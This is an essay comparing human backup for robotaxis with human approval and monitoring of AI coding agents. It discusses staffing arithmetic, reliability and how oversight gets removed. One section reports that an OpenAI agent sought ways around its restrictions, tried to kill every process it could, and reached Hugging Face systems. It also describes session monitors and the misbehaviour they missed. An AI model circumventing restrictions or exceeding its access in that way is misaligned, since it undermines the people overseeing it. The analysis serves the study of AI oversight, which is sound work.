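A staffing ratio that works well on an ordinary day can fail in a blackout. Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for its fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo doesn't publish how often the cars request help or how long each answer takes, but suppose each car sends a request every 30 minutes and each answer takes half a minute. The workers can then answer 140 requests a minute, and the cars send an average of 100.

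If the cars send their requests independently, busy moments in one place are mostly offset by quiet ones elsewhere. More than 140 requests would arrive in the same minute only about once every 11 days, and the delay would be short.

Now suppose the lights fail in a district with 600 of the cars. Each car reaches a dark light after two minutes of driving and asks for confirmation. The other 2,400 cars still send 80 requests a minute. If the workers answer those first, they can answer only 60 a minute from the blackout district. Each car there alternates between driving for two minutes and waiting for *W* minutes, so

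600 cars = 60 answers a minute × (2 + W) minutes

which gives W = 8. A car would wait eight minutes at every dark light, and 480 of the 600 would be standing still at any moment. The queue wouldn't clear while the power was out, because each car that got an answer would soon be asking for another.

Waymo could cut the wait to one minute by doubling its staff to 140, but that is expensive for an event that happens once a year. It could instead have the cars ask at only one dark traffic light in ten, which would reduce requests to 30 a minute, well within what the workers could handle. This would cost almost nothing, but it would remove most of the human checks.

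The real blackout was much milder than this example. Waymo's cars averaged about two long stops each over 11 hours, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Most cars evidently didn't need to request help at every light, or got a quick response when they did.

Waymo mainly chose to reduce its cars' requests for confirmation. It can now mark a blackout area so that cars there ask less often, and staff get an alert when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly rise. According to Axios, a Waymo lawyer told a federal safety forum that a car in such an area should "trust its opinion and proceed" even without a reply. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment.

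Waymo therefore relied less on human backup after it failed. That may be the right decision, given how many dark traffic lights the cars crossed. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how often a remote worker had told a car not to go, which Waymo's account of the blackout doesn't include.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal car safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026)). Such staff would help in emergencies that nobody has programmed the cars to expect. A fix for dark traffic lights, for example, wouldn't necessarily help with holiday crowds. Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco again on July 4, 2026, and Lurie asked the state for new standards covering major events and emergencies, according to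 ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026).

### Twenty agents and one reviewer

The same arithmetic applies to software agents. Suppose one person reviews requests from 20 agents, each agent asks for approval every half hour, and each review takes a minute. The reviewer then spends 40 minutes of every hour on reviews. If the agents ask independently, a request typically waits about a minute before the reviewer gets to it.

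Then the company's login service fails. All 20 agents hit the same error and ask permission to try something else. The last one gets its answer after 20 minutes, and any agent whose new plan also fails rejoins the queue. Copies of the same model doing similar work share software and services, so their requests probably coincide more often than those from cars in different cities.

A queue usually does less harm with agents than it did in San Francisco, because a waiting agent doesn't block an ambulance. The greater danger is that a reviewer facing 20 nearly identical prompts will approve them all at once. That saves 19 minutes, but if the decision is wrong, 20 agents will act on it.

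Companies also have to decide what an agent does when nobody answers. An agent that asks a question at one in the morning may wait eight hours, so its owner may want to treat silence as consent. Doing so is reasonable for an edit that someone can reverse in the morning, but for a payment or a deletion it would remove the approval step when nobody could notice a mistake. The break-even rule for approval also favours review when the likely loss is large.

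### A quick answer that was wrong

Human backup can also fail by giving a wrong answer. In Austin in January 2026, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo car that the school bus in front of it did not have active signals. According to NTSB's preliminary account, the car was heading in the opposite direction to the bus, four other vehicles passed the bus after the Waymo stopped and before the worker replied, and another followed the Waymo past it. The worker may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading, but investigators haven't said so.

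Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the bus's stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

Waymo had already tried to fix its cars' behaviour around school buses. NHTSA began examining such incidents in October 2025, and on 10 December Waymo announced a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The wrong answer came a month later, and updating the cars' software can't stop a person from giving one. NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January and, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*, one on 25 March.

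If nobody had answered, the car would probably have stayed where it was until the bus left. But in the blackout, cars that got no answer stayed in the way. So no single response to silence is safe for every request. A company has to consider what the car is waiting for and what happens if it waits too long.

It could also ask for more confirmation when an answer would let a car end a legally required stop. A second worker could check each "no" answer to a question about a school bus, which would take little extra work because such questions are presumably rare. The equivalent for an AI agent would be needing a second person's approval before deleting a live database.

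### Cruise puts its drivers back

California's regulator made Cruise bring its safety drivers back 22 days after the October 2023 crash. On 24 October, the California DMV immediately and indefinitely suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and commercial deployment, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). Axios' *California suspends Cruise driverless vehicles in San Francisco* (2023) explains that Cruise could still operate with a safety driver. Two days after the suspension, the company paused its driverless cars everywhere.

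Cruise had a software repair within weeks of the October crash. On 7 November, it filed a recall affecting 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA. Cruise said in the recall report that a car with the new software would have stayed where it was after the crash. The company installed the software on its supervised test cars first.

Cruise estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could otherwise happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. California now requires 50,000 miles of driving in each testing phase. Even at the higher crash rate, a car would have a 99.5% chance of driving that far without such a crash, so ordinary road testing was very unlikely to find this fault before it hurt someone.

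But repairing the fault did not restore the permits. Cruise (2024) dates its pause in operations from 26 October 2023 to 13 May 2024, and the company never resumed driverless rides. A Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail attributes the company's closure to the loss of its permit. The closure ended its use of safety drivers.

### Aurora's observer changes seats

Aurora announced on 16 May 2025 that it would move a person into the driver's seat at the request of a supplier, PACCAR, rather than in response to a regulator or a crash. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reports that the company had begun driverless deliveries less than three weeks earlier.

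In *Updating Our Driverless Operations*, Aurora's chief executive, Urmson (2025), presents this as a small change. He writes that an observer had already been riding in the back on some trips and would now sit in front. He cites 2.7 million tests and more than 6,000 driverless miles as reasons for confidence that the truck didn't need an observer. The tests may be good evidence, but 6,000 miles is far too few to show anything about serious crashes.

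It isn't clear whether this observer was human backup. Insurance Journal reports that the person would be able to intervene if needed, which would make them a safety driver in an emergency. But an Aurora spokesperson told Heavy Duty Trucking that observers had no influence over a truck carrying commercial loads. If that's right, the observer was there to reassure PACCAR.

Aurora removed the observer by switching to trucks from another manufacturer, International. By October 2025, it was planning a fleet of them that would run without a "partner-requested observer", according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. It unveiled the trucks on 22 July 2026, about 14 months after the observer moved to the front, and planned to have 200 by the end of the year. A roadside specialist may still ride in the back on longer routes, but Aurora says that person won't observe the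 driving.

PACCAR may have been right to worry about its prototype parts, and new trucks may have solved that problem. The observer's departure is little evidence that the driving software had improved. It does show that a supplier can keep a person in the vehicle only until the customer finds another supplier.

### OpenAI pauses an agent and restores it

With no apparent outside pressure, OpenAI paused internal access to the long-running model that had published its contest results. The model could work for days or weeks and sometimes looked for ways around restrictions that had made earlier models give up. OpenAI's ordinary tests had not revealed this behaviour.

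The company then used the incidents to build new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that examines each session as a whole. OpenAI explains that a series of actions can be unacceptable even when each one looks harmless. If the monitor detects a problem, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

This brought back a person to make decisions, but only when software detects a problem, rather than before every command. Similarly, a Waymo car requests help when its software is uncertain. The user gets fewer questions and has more reason to read each one, but never sees a problem that the monitor misses.

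Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. In one of the misses, the model tried to end every process it had permission to end on the machine it was using. The command timed out before it ran, but that was luck and not a reason to rate the miss as low severity.

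OpenAI had restored limited access several weeks before it published its account on 20 July 2026, and had seen no serious circumvention since. That is encouraging, but the monitor is one of its main ways of detecting circumvention, and OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it ran in that time. It also gives no dates for the first incident, the pause or the return, so outsiders can't tell how quickly it reacted. OpenAI decided to pause, designed the tests and judged that the model had passed them, all without needing outside consent. Cruise needed a regulator's consent to remove its drivers again.

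OpenAI strengthened its controls again in August, after its agents reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites that incident as one reason. The changes listed in Constellation Research's *OpenAI* include stronger isolation, no internet access for some work, and monitoring that passes concerns up for further review. These changes mostly aim to contain damage and detect trouble early, and they don't depend on a person approving each action.

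### Bringing people back for some of the work

Humans can also be brought back for only part of a service. After California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 17 November 2026, the company needed people at the wheel there but could keep running driverless cars on city streets. The state acted because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), and Waymo linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

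Software companies can restore human approval just as selectively, as Anthropic did when it added a prompt to Claude Code's "accept edits" mode. An employer whose agent has caused an outage could require sign-off for changes to live systems but not for test commands. Companies have little incentive to publicise such a change, because they would have to describe the outage too.

Restoring approval for every action would take much more work. If 300 programmers' agents take 30,000 actions a day and each review takes ten seconds, reviewing them all would take 83 hours a day, or about 17 minutes per programmer, plus the disruption from interruptions. If 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample of agents built by other companies, reviewing only those would take 40 minutes a day for the whole company. An employer could reasonably spend several minutes on each one, provided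 the agents can reliably identify the irreversible actions.

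## Whether robotics shows where software agents are heading

In economics, a leading indicator is a measure that tends to change before the thing it helps to predict, as building permits do before house construction. People who treat robotics as a leading indicator for software agents could mean any of these:

- Robots lose their human backup before software agents do.
- Software agents lose theirs in the same order as robots did, and for similar reasons.
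- Robotics sets the standard of proof that a software company should meet before it removes the human.

The claims about timing and order are predictions, so events can show they are wrong. The claim about proof is a judgement about what companies ought to do, so it could be right even if every software company ignored it.

### A perfect ride in 2014

Andrej Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that many of his expectations about AI come from his five years at Tesla. Around 2014, a friend who worked on what is now Waymo took him for a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove so well that he thought the technology was very close. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public six years later, but Karpathy won't consider the job finished until self-driving is so widespread that people no longer need a driving licence.

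He blames the delay on the gap between a demonstration and a product, which is widest where failure has serious consequences. A Carnegie Mellon University truck was already driving itself on roads in 1986, but a demonstration only has to work once, in conditions its makers chose. A product has to work for strangers, wherever they use it.

Karpathy calls the work of making a system more reliable a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. In his experience, each nine takes the same amount of work. But each removes only a tenth as many failures as the one before, so customers notice less improvement each time. Tesla got through two or three nines while he worked there.

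Software agents need many nines of reliability because they take many actions. If each action succeeds 99.9% of the time and any failure spoils the job, an agent completes a 100-action job about 90% of the time. The table extends this calculation, which is an illustration and not Karpathy's own.

| Reliability of each action | 10 actions all succeed | 100 actions all succeed | 1,000 actions all succeed |
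| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A job ten times as long requires about a tenth of the error rate per action, such as 99.9% reliability instead of 99%, to keep the same chance of success. This overstates the reliability needed for much of programming, because a coding agent can run a test, see that it failed and try again. An agent that fixes nine in ten of its own mistakes cuts its error rate by a factor of ten without any improvement in the underlying model. Retrying doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone, as with a sent email or a car collision.

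A human reviewer who catches a share *c* of the errors also adds −log₁₀(1 − c) nines of reliability, so one who catches 90% adds one nine and one who catches half adds 0.3. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the automated check blocked 89%, which adds almost a whole nine. The hired testers refused 13.6%, which adds about a sixteenth of a nine. Removing a reviewer like that hardly reduces reliability, whereas removing one who catches 90% loses a full nine, which took Tesla about two years to gain.

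The claim that every nine takes equal work is one company's rule of thumb, and it can't be true of testing unless each trial keeps taking less work. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim of 99.9% reliability, 30,000 for 99.99% and 300,000 for 99.999%. A car company has to drive those extra trials on real roads or rely on a simulator, while a software company can run more copies of its agent. Software could therefore reach the later nines much faster than cars did, at least for failures that show up in trials.

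### Seven years without a mistake

Karpathy argued that failures in serious software, like failures in driving, can do great harm. A mistake in a live product can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he called the possible damage "almost unbounded". He made an exception for "vibe coding", in which people describe the program they want and don't look closely at the code.

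Patel responded that people often blame this cost for driving's slow progress. By his figures, a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and a coding agent that had to go seven years without one would be much harder to release. (At the American average of about 13,500 miles a year, 400,000 miles would take nearly 30 years, but his argument doesn't depend on the figure.)

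He added that an agent would get through seven years' worth of work in far less time. If the agents of a company's 300 programmers together take 30,000 actions a day and one action in ten million is catastrophic, the company would have a catastrophe about every 11 months, despite an excellent record per action.

Patel then argued that self-driving engineers spent much of the decade on problems that today's models have already solved. They had to build software that could recognise what it saw and respond sensibly to something slightly unfamiliar, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Language models now come with much of this ability. On this view, moving an agent into a new field is like taking a working robotaxi to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

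Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this comes without extra work, because language models still make mistakes and have many gaps. He also thought that software engineering is much broader than driving, which is a single task. Waymo's expansion to 15 metropolitan areas by October 2026 supports Patel's view of new cities. But it doesn't show that an agent can take on new kinds of work as easily, because streets in Phoenix and Austin have much more in common than a software test and a hospital record.

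Patel won the argument on cost. Another copy of a model costs much less than another car, and an agent doing desk work can usually take longer to respond than a car in traffic, so it can run on a larger model. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical, and expected software to spread much faster.

He still thought that agents would face their own versions of self-driving's legal, insurance and social problems. He wondered, for example, what the equivalent would be of people putting a traffic cone on a Waymo. Prompt injection is probably the closest, but it's worse because hidden instructions can make an agent work for the attacker, while the cone only stops the car.

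### What Karpathy changed his mind about

In that interview, Karpathy predicted a "decade of agents", because the agents of the time couldn't operate a computer well or remember what someone had told them, and so couldn't do an employee's job. Two months later, he thought coding agents had crossed a threshold. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* calls this a dramatic reversal. In February 2026 he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post quoted by Willison (2026). Another programmer, in *November Inflection* (2026), dates the change to November and mainly credits Claude Opus 4.5.

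Karpathy's reversal is smaller than it looks. In October, he had also called the early agents extremely impressive and said he used them daily. He later changed how much work he would give them, but in February he still thought they needed human judgement and oversight, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is unrecognizable now that AI agents actually work*.

By March, Karpathy had gone further, saying in No Priors' *Andrej Karpathy on code agents, autoresearch and the loopy era of AI* that he had probably not typed a line of code since December, and that people who want the most from agents have to take themselves out of the loop. His example was AutoResearch, a project in which he gave an agent an objective, a way to measure success and limits on what it could change, then left it overnight to improve the training of a small language model. The agent found better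 settings than he had, despite his two decades of doing such work by hand.

But he hadn't given his personal agent access to his email or calendar, because he was "still a little bit suspicious" of it and worried about security and privacy. He had let the same agent control his home's lights, heating and security system. A mistake with a security system could also be serious, so he doesn't seem to have decided what to hand over based only on how much damage a mistake could do.

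In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an AI-written account of one of his talks that he read and published, Karpathy (2026) gives an example of a mistake that a person still needs to catch. An agent building his restaurant app matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address. The code looked sensible, but a customer may pay with one address and log in with another. A test that also assumed the two addresses were the same would have passed.

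None of this contradicts the march of nines, because an agent can be reliable enough to save a programmer a weekend's work and still be several nines short of the reliability needed to handle strangers' money unattended. But in March, Karpathy described self-driving as the first application of robotics and predicted that the physical world would lag behind the digital one.

### Which field went first

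The dates below combine Karpathy's recollections with the histories of Waymo and Claude Code.

| | Robotaxis | Coding agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early attempt | 1986: Carnegie Mellon's truck | About 2016: OpenAI's Universe project, whose agents used web pages by keyboard and mouse |
| Performance that convinced Karpathy | About 2014 | December 2025 |
| Members of the public use it with nobody supervising each move | 2020, in Phoenix | By late 2025, among users who auto-approved everything |
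| The company makes this the normal way to use it | 2020 in Phoenix, then city by city | August 2026, for most Claude Code plans |
| Who still answers its questions in late 2026 | Remote staff | The user, when the agent asks or the automated check keeps blocking it |

Robotaxis operated without human backup about five years before coding agents did, but coding agents took much less time to go from product to unattended use. Claude Code came out in early 2025 and auto mode became its default about 18 months later, whereas six years passed between Karpathy's ride and Waymo's public service. These durations depend heavily on the starting point. Measured from the earliest attempts in the table, cars took 34 years and software agents about ten. Karpathy, who worked on Universe, thinks it came far too early because its agents had no language model to build on.

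The order of events also differs. The convincing demonstration of self-driving cars came years before anyone rode in one unsupervised. Programmers didn't need a company or a regulator to agree that agents were ready, so they were already leaving agents to work alone when Karpathy became convinced.

People have probably stopped supervising a larger share of the work in software than in taxi driving. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began in bypass mode. In early 2026, Waymo gave 400,000 rides a week, about 0.4% of the 100 million weekly taxi and ride-hailing trips that Zvi estimates for the United States in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. These shares aren't strictly comparable, since one covers a single product's users and the other a national market, but the gap is very large.

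Zvi thinks such a small share is misleading. He compares self-driving cars to Covid-19 in January 2020, when the numbers were tiny but growing exponentially. Waymo's weekly rides rose from 100,000 in August 2024 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling about every six months. Growth then slowed. Rides reached 400,000 by February 2026, which implies a doubling time of about 15 months, and a prediction market cited by Zvi had expected 500,000 by the end of 2025. Zvi may still be right about the direction, because California alone had about 350,000 driverless rides a week in September 2026. But robotaxis would have to grow faster than Waymo did in 2025 to catch up with coding agents soon.

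Humanoid robots are behind robotaxis in removing human backup. When 1X opened orders for its home robot, it still offered remote operators for unfamiliar chores, though many programmers had already stopped approving their coding agents' commands. Robots therefore don't always lose human backup before software agents do, although robotaxis lost it before coding agents.

The claim could still hold for software whose mistakes are as serious as a crash, such as agents that make large payments or change hospital records. An agent that does either without human approval would be more comparable to a robotaxi than one that edits a project folder. If banks routinely let agents make large, irreversible payments without approval while robotaxis still send questions about traffic lights to remote staff, the claim will have proved wrong for this software too.

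### Decider first, supervisor later

Human roles changed in a different order in software than in robotics. In Koopman's terms, Waymo removed the human supervisor but kept the human decider, while Claude Code's users stopped being deciders and became supervisors.

The motives also differ. A robotaxi company removes the driver mainly to save wages, and it has to believe that the car can manage alone. A programmer who removes an approval step wants to stop being interrupted, and may not think the agent has become any safer. The claim that software repeats the robots' pattern is therefore wrong about how the removal began.

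The removal of human backup from robots may show where removing human approval of AI agents' actions leads. OpenAI's session monitor and Claude Code's auto mode both let software decide when to involve a person, much as a Waymo car does. If this becomes standard, the person who approves an agent's actions will have a job like a Waymo remote assistant's.

Two developments would count against the idea that software agents are following robotics. Developers might go back to asking a person about every command, which would mean that letting software choose when to ask had missed too much. Or they might stop involving people at all, even in irreversible actions, which would go well beyond anything robotaxi companies have done.

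### Adoption as a speed limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use self-driving to explain how quickly AI changes the world. They distinguish inventing a method, such as language models, from innovation, which turns the method into products. Adoption happens when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the product's wider spread through society, which may require new laws, habits and ways of running a company. They argue that diffusion is slow wherever safety is critical.

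In a set of slides, Narayanan uses self-driving cars as his example of adoption limiting innovation. He argues that AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing, so each improvement to the cars has to reach the road before the next one can be made. A company can't find out how its cars behave around school buses in Austin until they drive there, and they can't drive there until people trust them enough to allow it.

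Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in its own laboratory. The essay traces Waymo's development back 20 years. The disagreement matters for human backup because a system that can learn most of what it needs in a laboratory could be almost ready to work alone when it is first deployed, while one that has to learn in use will need people around it while it learns.

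Coding agents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account of learning better than their expectation that change will be slow. Agents do improve through use, as Anthropic's collection of real overstepping actions shows, but programmers start using them almost immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that most coding isn't safety-critical, since they analyse highly consequential tasks separately. Their view would be hard to defend if hospitals and power companies dropped approval steps as fast as programmers did.

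They also expect people to stay in control and, according to the critical essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, predict that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI. Waymo has moved only partly in that direction, because it still pays remote staff but needs far fewer of them than it would drivers. For software, the prediction would fail if companies ran many more agents without employing more people to direct, check or stop them.

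### Five lessons from cars

Missy Cummings, who had previously worked at NHTSA, made a detailed case for learning from self-driving in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). In her view, self-driving cars and language models share a weakness because both make statistical guesses about what comes next without understanding the situation.

She first argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer rather than removing it. The same happens when an automated check replaces a person at the approval step. An engineer who writes a bad rule for the check can harm every customer's project, whereas a tired programmer who approves a bad command harms one.

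Her second lesson is that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. By May 2022, NHTSA had received 758 complaints about Tesla cars braking for no obvious reason. Language models can be just as erratic, giving a different answer when only the word order of a question changes.

Cummings also argues that guessing can't replace judgement. In June 2022, a Cruise car began a left turn, wrongly predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, and stopped in the middle of the junction, where the other car hit it. Her view that language models could not tell whether their own guesses were good enough now looks too strong. Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, which suggests that current models have some ability to detect their own uncertainty, though not that they detect it every time it matters.

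Her fourth lesson is about maintenance. A Cruise car hit the back of a bendy bus in March 2023 because its software had estimated the bus's position using the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected the correct laser measurements. Zvi's account of the interview describes a similar problem Karpathy had in 2025. He had written his own version of a standard tool for training a model across several chips, and coding agents kept trying to use the standard one. In both cases, the system relied on what it had learned to expect despite having information that showed otherwise.

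Finally, she points out that a car that stops safely can still cause trouble for a whole city. She describes a driver caught among 20 Cruise cars that had lost their connection and stopped. The problem later recurred on a much larger scale during the San Francisco blackout.

Cummings concludes that companies shouldn't police themselves and regulators should set operating limits for AI systems and issue permits. She opposes a ban or pause. Interconnects' *Cruise's collisions and adapting to AI*, from the same year, also uses robotaxis to illustrate what happens when AI products reach the public, but notes that language models were moving faster.

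In *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) use the comparison to plan how human oversight of agents could be reduced. Agents would first advise people, then share decisions with them, then work alone within limits while people review the results. In the last stage, people would only set policy. A developer would reduce oversight only after measurable improvement. Cheng and colleagues expect agents to move through these stages faster than cars did, because software gets feedback sooner and carries less physical risk.

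Cheng and colleagues' plan is sensible, but they give the car industry too much credit. They attribute its success partly to transparency about what the cars can and can't do, yet all seven companies that answered Senator Markey refused to say how often their vehicles need human help. A software company that copied what robotaxi companies do would publish much less than Cheng and colleagues want.

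### Where cars and code differ

Driving's standard of proof suits software only to the extent that failures in the two fields are similar. The most obvious difference, which Cummings points out, is that a car can kill people, whereas a language model may produce nonsense. But she was comparing cars with chatbots, and an agent that takes actions can do far more harm than a chatbot. Still, most coding mistakes waste a few hours, and Karpathy's example of leaked Social Security numbers is a rare extreme. This favours requiring less proof for routine commands and something closer to driving's standard for the few that could cause a disaster.

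Failures are also easier to notice on the road than in software, because a crash leaves damaged vehicles, witnesses and often a police report. An absence of reported failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a software agent than for a self-driving car. A software company would need to have people check a random sample of its agent's actions in detail for harm before it could claim a comparable record.

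Driving is also a single task. A robotaxi's clean record on its usual streets is good evidence of how it will drive there next week, but 30,000 safe test commands are almost no evidence of how an agent would handle an invoice. Relying on a safe record to remove human backup therefore works best for agents with one narrow job and worst for general assistants.

Because software is easy to copy, a developer can gather in a day the operating experience that took Waymo years, which makes it easier to show that an agent is reliable. But a faulty update can also reach every user that day. A car company that finds a fault has to recall a few thousand vehicles, while an agent's developer may have to find out what the agent did in millions of sessions before the fault was noticed.

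Most people on the road try not to crash, including those who stop robotaxis by putting traffic cones on them. Someone who writes a prompt injection wants the agent to fail and will keep changing the wording until it does, so the agent's developer also needs evidence from people paid to attack the agent.

The last difference is that a programmer can turn off approval, while a Waymo passenger can't dismiss the remote staff. A standard of proof that binds only the maker would therefore govern little beyond the default setting. To protect people from programmers who turn off approval to save time, the standard would also have to limit what users can turn off.

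Of these differences, only the smaller physical risk is a good reason to ask for less evidence. Invisible failures, unbounded tasks and deliberate attacks are reasons to ask for more evidence per action, or at least different evidence. Software agents are easy to copy, which mainly makes that evidence quicker to collect.

Insurers may be the first to learn whether the standard of proof for driverless cars is worth applying to software agents. They could compare claims for two groups of agents: those whose makers counted harmful actions and let outsiders check a sample, and those whose makers only gave assurances that they were safe. If both groups caused the same losses doing similar work, there would be no good reason to adopt the standard, because the extra proof would have cost money without separating safe agents from dangerous ones.
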